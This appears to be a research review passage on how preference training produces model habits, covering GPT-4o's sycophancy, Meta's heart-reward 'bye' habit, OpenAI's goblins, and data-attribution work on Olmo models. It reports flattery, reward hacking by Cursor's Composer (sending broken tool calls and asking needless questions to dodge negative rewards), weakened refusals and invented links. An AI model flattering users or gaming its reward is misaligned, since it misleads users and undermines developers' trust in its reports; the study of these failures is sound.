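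DPO also seems to depend more than RLHF on how well the answers in the data are written. When Morimura and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on preference data of varying quality, its results varied more under DPO than under RLHF with a separate reward model. They suggest this is because DPO learns only from the answers it is given, whereas in RLHF the policy generates new ones.

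## 2025 and 2026: Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts that trace two of ChatGPT's habits to reward signals. An update in April 2025 made the GPT-4o model flatter its users, and later that year newer models began to mention goblins. Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's habits this way, because they can't see the rewards or the data.

### Do people choose answers that agree with them?

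Before the GPT-4o update, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had asked whether people's choices teach models sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's published comparisons. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight in the Bradley-Terry formula. It correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

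Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that an answer would be chosen, though truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. But a 56% chance corresponds to a weight of 0.24, which at β = 0.1 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 92%.

In practice, optimising against a reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The picked answers were less likely to give in to users' wrong suggestions or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model began to repeat mistakes about poems more often and to give more praise to arguments that the user liked. The model was already sycophantic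 when this stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

The researchers also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing answers, because they were the best of 4,096 samples according to another reward model, while the corrections explained nothing. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

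Agreement is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last column of the table leaves out the ties:

| Data set | More agreeable answer chosen | Tie | Less agreeable answer chosen | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
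|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak because the gap between the first and third columns is at most 10.6 points. But a reward model learns nothing about agreement from ties. When ties are excluded, the more agreeable answer won almost six times in ten in the first two data sets, which would be enough to produce a strong habit at a low β.

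Their other objection is better. When a user's factual claim was valid, the gap was more than 14 points in the first two data sets, and raters were right to prefer agreement. When a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As with hedging, a reward model that can't distinguish justified from unjustified agreement may still learn to favour agreement in general.

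Preference training may also matter less than researchers had assumed. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models before and after it. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after SFT and then after preference training:

| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Mirrors the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
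| SmolLM3 | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The last measure had already risen by 27 to 35 points between the end of pretraining and the end of SFT. Only Olmo 3 got worse on all three measures, and it is also the model in which Blank and colleagues traced a similar habit to preference pairs. The preference data for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from language models, so these results are limited evidence about the effects of training on users' votes.

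### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

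A new reward can have this effect without changing the old one, because training uses their sum. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are flattering, β is 0.1, and the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer. Training then cuts the share of flattering answers to about 5%. A second reward that adds 0.2 points for flattery raises the share to 27%, which testers might overlook. If another change adds 0.2 points more, the total reward for flattery becomes positive and the share rises to 73%.

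The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so a model trained to win votes had an advantage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

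The flattery appeared with the update, which is good evidence that something in the update caused it. The evidence that the votes caused it is weaker, because the rollback reversed every change at once and OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward. The company described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI also did not say which votes were responsible for the sycophancy. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict votes on single answers. He suspects the thumbs-up votes more than the thumbs-down votes, since people mostly press thumbs-down out of frustration. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as is always the case with users' votes.

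A reward model of this kind can't show whether it favours flattery because of thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. Suppose 10,000 ordinary answers get 80 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down votes, a ratio of four to one. The same number of flattering answers could reach eight to one with 160 up and 20 down, because users reward flattery, or with 80 up and 10 down, because users punish answers without it. Either way, the model's estimate of the odds of a thumbs-up doubles, and flattery adds ln 2, or about 0.69 points, to the score. OpenAI has not published the vote counts that would distinguish these cases.

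### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the effect of user feedback directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, so most negative examples were answers that nobody had reacted to.

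The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and only the weight of the Love reward differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
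| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The model's tone also became more cheerful. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. The versions differed only in this weight, so this is much stronger evidence than OpenAI's that a reward from user feedback can create a habit.

This happened because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, and the reward model apparently treated signs that the user was leaving as evidence of satisfaction.

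The habit grew less than the tilt formula predicts. The first 0.1 of weight multiplied the odds of "bye" by about 2.8. Tripling the weight should cube that factor and put "bye" in about 14% of answers, but it appeared in only 2.8%. The helpfulness reward may have limited the habit, or training may have stopped well short of the optimum.

Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The messages without a heart may have contributed to this. A closing question invites the user to continue, so these messages probably ended with a question more often than those with a heart, whether or not users minded being asked. Han and colleagues did not publish how many messages without a heart ended with a question.

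The team noticed that the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users rarely put a heart on them. Removing such examples with a simple safety filter barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions. This case is closer to a habit learned from negative data, but the experiment didn't measure how often the policies refused, and a missing heart is much weaker evidence of dislike than a thumbs-down.

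### Habits that avoid negative feedback

Developers of coding tools have described habits that negative feedback did drive. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

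0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Staying silent therefore has a higher expected reward than making a suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Without the penalty, a suggestion could never score worse than silence. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated, but it had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher.

The same incentive had unintended effects on Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor turns users' responses to Composer's work into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report two habits that let the model escape negative rewards:

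- The developers had discarded examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one for reading files. Composer began to send broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those examples as negative.
- Composer also began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward did not punish it for code that it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits fell steeply until the developers changed the reward.

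In both cases the developers knew the reward rule and changed it when they found the habit, although they published no controlled comparison. But these habits arose because the policy moved towards behaviour that the reward did not penalise, not because of an accidental trait of the negative examples. The feedback also came from how users responded to the work, and Cursor doesn't mention thumbs-down votes.

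A measure based on acceptance can also encourage a model to attempt less. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company had optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company began to also count how many suggested characters users kept.

### The goblins

OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the search. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. That did not seem alarming at the time, but with GPT-5.4 mentions of the creatures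 became much more common, and the company investigated again.

Most of them came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the world's strangeness. This personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy answer had about 78 times as many mentions as the average answer without it. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. The prompt could explain some of the difference, but not why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next.

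The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the data sets.

But an answer with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblins with other metaphors and scoring the answers again would have tested whether the word itself mattered. The 76.2% figure is the share of data sets in which the preference appeared, not how much a goblin raised an answer's score.

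The developers had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. The tilt formula would predict no increase where there was no reward, but a real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy answers to the others. It did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would have shown whether something else was raising both rates.

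Later training could strengthen the habit, because developers reuse a model's answers as examples for SFT. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Once a model learns the habit by imitation, removing the original reward may not stop it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 dropped. The drop confirms that most of them came from that personality, but since the model stayed the same, it doesn't show how the model had learned to write them. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data.

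Those fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. This rebound fits OpenAI's account of reused answers, but GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the original reward, and OpenAI did not report results for a model trained after both fixes. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that the model should not mention certain creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the list.

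The goblin investigation is still more convincing than the one into GPT-4o, because OpenAI identified a specific reward, measured its bias and followed the habit through training. But ChatGPT's goblins have no known starting point in the data, unlike those that researchers have since planted as a test. OpenAI did not explain how it built the Nerdy reward or whether it used preference pairs. If it did, the fault could lie with rejected answers that happened never to mention a goblin. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests this, however, and it describes only a reward that scored creature metaphors too highly.

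## 2026: Tracing habits to particular preference pairs

Unlike OpenAI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the preference pairs used to train its Olmo models, and copies of each model from before and after preference training. In 2026 several teams used this material to predict a model's habits from the pairs, remove or relabel the pairs they suspected of causing those habits, and retrain the model.

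### Dolci and its rejected answers

Dolci is the training data that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. Its preference data for the seven-billion-parameter chat model contains about 260,000 pairs, which Blank and colleagues group by origin. In 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and no judge compared them. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations with several turns.

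Ai2 had good reason to use such weak rejected answers. In an experiment with the reasoning version of Olmo 3, training it to imitate the 32-billion-parameter model's answers lowered its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO with those same answers as the chosen ones and the weak model's as the rejected ones instead raised the score to 72.9.

But in half of Dolci, the label also reveals which model wrote the answer. Curci and colleagues found that policies trained on such fixed pairs did worse on benchmarks. These policies also learned to tell chosen from rejected answers more accurately than policies trained on data from many models (a difference of about 27%). Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, raised the average score of three out of four policies, but not to the level reached with judged data.

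### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to know what a model would learn from Dolci before training it. They took a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters that had been through SFT, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity. This is a network that breaks the activity down into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as bold text or an apology. They then compared the two answers in each pair:

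1. Run both answers through the model, record which features are active, and group features that tend to be active together.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by the features that appear anywhere in the two answers, ignoring which answer they appear in.
3. Give a feature +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. Average this over each group of features and each cluster of pairs.
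4. Subtract the average for all the other pairs. Otherwise many features would stand out merely because chosen answers are longer.
5. Keep a result only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

Like the Bradley-Terry weight, step 3 doesn't show which side of the data is unusual, because the average can be the same in either case. In the earlier example, it is −0.1 for both data sets.

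A second version of the method first finds a group of similar prompts, such as requests for help with a sensitive problem. It then compares how chosen and rejected answers differ in that group with how they differ in the rest of the data.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The first method's predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes in features (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-specific method's predictions accounted for 58%.

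Bhalla and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the prompt groups, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. That may be too few to change the model noticeably. About 100 planted pairs were enough to teach Zhang and colleagues' reward model to prefer lists, but the answers in each of those pairs differed in nothing else, and no other data counteracted them. An average over 260 pairs is also noisier than one over a whole data set.

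The 0.9 comes from test prompts drawn from Dolci, so the fit may be looser for requests unlike those in the training data. The figure also describes features inside the model, so a person or another language model still has to work out what habit a group of features stands for.

### Refusals, links, physics and formatting

The most serious habit was refusing less often. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen answer complies with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. Many of these requests present the harmful part as fiction or as a hypothetical. Models complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so they seem to have learned to refuse less in general. This is consistent with Olmo 3's own results, in which the 32-billion-parameter chat model's safety score fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, while most of its other scores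 rose.

Ai2 (2026) describes these pairs as part of the cause. The fixed pairing of a large and a small model might have contributed, because Geng and colleagues found the larger of two Qwen models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. The pairing can't be the whole explanation, since refusals also weakened after training on data that a judge labelled.

The prompt-specific method found stranger habits, including one that few developers would think to test for. One small cluster consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers described the scene vividly, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the model wrote such stories enthusiastically after DPO.

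For two other habits, the published examples show the change in the model's answers but not what the rejected answers lacked:

- When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more links. The researchers checked a selection by hand and found that almost all were invented. Goodfire suggests that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like instead of how to help.
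- When users presented nonsensical or pseudo-profound theories of physics, the trained model praised them, whereas the earlier version had replied neutrally. General tests of sycophancy barely changed, so they would have missed this.

DPO also made answers more heavily formatted. The researchers measured this by searching the text for bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. These traits appeared across many kinds of prompts, which made them easier to predict than the physics habit.

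### Testing repairs on planted goblins

Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of repair, each meant to stop DPO from teaching a particular trait:

- Data filtering removes the examples, or only the words, that express the trait.
- Reward shaping subtracts a multiple, λ, of a trait score from the reward. If lists have a weight of 0.64, subtracting 0.64 for each list cancels the incentive, and subtracting more gives the model a reason to avoid them.
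- Activation steering shifts the model's internal activity towards the trait during training, so that the model does not need to learn the trait to fit the data. The shift is absent when people use the model.
- Inoculation prompting does the same with words. An instruction asks for the trait during training, and the developers leave it out afterwards.

They first tested these repairs on the habits they had planted, including a tendency to mention goblins, inspired by the one OpenAI had investigated. The model with that habit mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions before the repairs, and substantially less often afterward. Removing individual words worked less well for planted traits that affect a whole answer, such as overconfidence or cheerfulness.

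The test was easier than finding an unknown habit because the researchers already knew which traits to look for. They built a detector for each trait from separate examples written with and without it. Goodfire adds that its method for finding habits also identified the goblins. But the planted traits were in the chosen answers, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a flaw in the rejected ones.

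### Which repairs worked on Dolci

Results on the real habits were mixed:

| Habit | Best result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals | Refusals of harmful requests recovered, with most of DPO's benchmark gains intact | Methods varied, and inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement |
| Heavier formatting | Close to the level before DPO | Targeting one trait also reduced others |
| Invented links | A statistically reliable reduction | Still more links than before DPO |
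| Flattery in physics | Lower on average | Could be due to chance |
| Fan fiction | Lower on average | Could be due to chance |
| Naming the benchmark a question comes from | Lower on average | Could be due to chance |

Reward shaping was the most consistent way to restore refusals in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering can only prevent what models would have learned from the removed data, but reward shaping with a larger λ could make models refuse harmful requests more often than they had before DPO.

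The researchers first applied activation steering while the model processed the chosen answers, but this worked poorly. The model became less responsive to that kind of steering, and they suspect it had learned to work around the intervention. Steering toward refusal while the model processed the rejected answers worked better. This suggests that the contrast with rejected refusals mattered. But the intervention changed the model's internal activity, not the data, so it doesn't show what the model would have learned from different rejected answers.

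Repairs aimed at one formatting trait also affected others because the traits occur together. A detector for bold text may respond to heavily formatted text in general, and filtering on its scores then removes tables and emojis too. Detectors made from sparse-autoencoder features were more precise but reduced formatting less. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a single trait such as bold may be split between several features, so a repair that uses only some of them misses part of the trait.

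Repairing only the DPO data can fail, as it did with the fan fiction. The researchers removed the matching preference pairs with a keyword search, yet DPO still made the habit somewhat stronger. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. Under the tilt formula, DPO multiplies the starting policy's probabilities, so other pairs that favour fan fiction or compliance could strengthen a habit that SFT had taught.

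Similarly, general sycophancy was already high after SFT, and DPO changed it only slightly. Stronger reward shaping brought it back to roughly the SFT level but no lower, while benchmark accuracy began to fall. When the researchers used the same technique to make a model more playful, its playfulness increased steadily with λ. They conclude that a repair works only if the preference data contains a clear enough signal.

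### Removing pairs and swapping their labels

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a loss of refusals in an older model, OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had refused before, but only when they came with an instruction about length, tone or format.

The preference data had about 378,000 pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4o graded answers from a selection of 20 models. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and the developers picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If the grading gave credit for following the user's instructions, refusals would tend to end up among the rejected answers, because a refusal does not follow them.

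The researchers collected 150 prompts on which only the DPO model complied. For each prompt, they averaged the SFT model's internal activity over the compliant answer and subtracted the same average for the refusal. They used the mean of these 150 differences, which they call a probe, as the direction for the unwanted behaviour. They then computed the difference in internal activity between the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference aligned with the probe.

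The data set had no consistent rule about what to refuse. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected answer refused. Many of these pairs involved requests for crude or mocking comedy. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels. In one of them, the chosen answer declined to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and tested it on 120 prompts that users had written to other chatbots:

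| Change to the data | Reduction in unwanted compliance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse school mathematics |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four models | 84% | No measurable loss in school mathematics |

Swapping the labels of a pair should have a larger effect than removing the pair. Suppose that in 100 pairs exactly one answer complies, and that the complying answer is chosen in 60 of them. The weight on compliance is then ln(60/40), or 0.405. Removing 20 of those 60 pairs brings the weight to zero, while swapping the labels of the same 20 brings it to −0.405. The actual difference between swapping and removing was smaller, perhaps because the rate of compliance cannot fall below zero.

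Removing the pairs selected with the probe reduced compliance much more than removing 30,000 random pairs as a control. It also reduced compliance more than removing pairs selected by a language model that rated how toxic the answers were, or by a method that estimates each pair's effect on training. With the smallest selection of pairs, however, both alternatives did better than the probe.

This is strong evidence that the selected pairs helped cause the behaviour. Removing all the answers from four models is less specific, because it also discards many unrelated pairs. None of these changes isolates the effect of the refusals among the rejected answers. The researchers could have isolated it by replacing those refusals with poor answers that complied, while leaving the chosen answers unchanged.

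### A habit spread across the whole data set

Blank and colleagues also tested how readily Olmo 3 abandons correct answers. They asked the model 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and challenged its correct answers with eleven different replies, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up 12.5% of these answers after SFT and 31.6% after DPO. When they applied the same probe method to this habit, removing 60,000 pairs had little effect.

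The pairs contained no obvious cause of sycophancy. Only 4% were conversations with several turns, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken user. A language model rated 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Based on these counts, one would have expected DPO to make the model less sycophantic.

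The habit grew with the amount of data. The model gave up 14.3% of its answers after training on 10,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. This supports the researchers' view that many pairs each contribute a little.

They also trained Olmo 3 on answers from other pairs of models. Three of these runs took the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and varied the model that wrote the rejected ones:

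| Source of rejected answers | How often that model gives up correct answers | How often Olmo 3 does so after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 15.8% |

The source of the rejected answers therefore made a large difference, even though the chosen answers always came from the same model. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the first run.) This is some of the most direct evidence that rejected answers can influence a habit in a realistic data set, although the three models differ in much more than sycophancy.

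Blank and colleagues think the trained model learns the difference in sycophancy between the two models. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76. But this explanation doesn't fit the table well. Qwen3-14B gives up answers slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, so rejecting its answers should have produced slightly more sycophancy, but it produced about half as much. Choosing Qwen3-14B's answers over Qwen3-4B's should have reduced sycophancy, but it raised the rate to 24.5%.

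Part of the signal may be a more general difference between large and small models, but one comparison favours the researchers' account. In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model gives up answers more often. Choosing its answers over the larger model's raised the rate to 17.9%, while choosing the larger model's answers left it at 11.9%.

The increase also depended on how the user worded the challenge. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and 96.7% after DPO.

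### When filtering hardly changes the model

Habits that SFT brings out may be harder still to remove. J Rosser and Lee (2026) trained Olmo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples and tried to remove seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each habit, using probes, a language-model judge and other methods, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

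For almost every habit, removing the examples traced to it reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-ranked 10% of examples did not make the model use such phrases less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Refusal was the exception, as filtering reduced it and adding the removed examples to a training set of only programming problems brought it back.

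The ranking methods could work. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of test questions. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language-model judge ranked highest reduced the rate to zero, while removing 6,000 at random reduced it only to 13.9%.

The researchers suspect that most of the habits already existed before SFT. Olmo 3's earlier training included mathematics, code and examples of assistants following instructions, so SFT may mainly have prompted the model to act as an assistant, with the habits that involves. Training on programming problems alone also produced most of the habits, which fits this explanation. The habits could also have been spread too thinly through the SFT data for filtering to remove them.

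Unlike the Goodfire experiments, this one used SFT data, which has no rejected answers, so there was no contrast between two answers to remove. Rosser and Lee also trained a small adapter on 1% of the SFT data, and only 49% of the resulting model's answers passed their test of a usable assistant reply, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. Their result is a reason not to blame preference pairs for every habit, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that particular pairs weakened refusals.

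### An artifact that a policy did not exploit

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined whether a policy uses an artifact known to be in its training data. The data were multiple-choice questions in mathematics, programming and science. The correct option was a passage from a real document, and a language model had written all the wrong ones, so a policy could learn to pick the text that looked human without solving the problem.

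The artifact was detectable but weak. Xin trained a classifier on five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, and it scored a random correct option above a random wrong one 56.2% of the time. A single yes-or-no trait would separate the options equally well if it were about 12 percentage points more common among correct options than wrong ones. The figure was 41.6% for programming questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. In all ten programming questions that Xin inspected, the wrong options were copies of the correct code with one small change, so they had almost the same style.

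Xin then trained two copies of a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. One learned from the original questions and the other from a version in which a language model had reworded all the options, or restyled them in the case of code, which removed the difference in origin. Xin then tested whether restoring one wrong option to its original wording would make the copies choose it over the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points for the copy trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on the artifact had not made the copy more vulnerable to it.

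The set-up differs from preference training because a program rewarded the policy for giving the correct letter. Training used neither a reward model, which could have learned a bias from the wrong options, nor DPO, which would have made those options less likely. The policy could still have learned the shortcut, but it was not rewarded for writing in a more human style.

The test was also weak. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run for each policy. On the reworded questions, the two policies scored 21.2% and 23.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so neither had learned to solve them. Their drops in accuracy differed by about five of the 900 test questions. A stronger artifact or longer training might give a different result.
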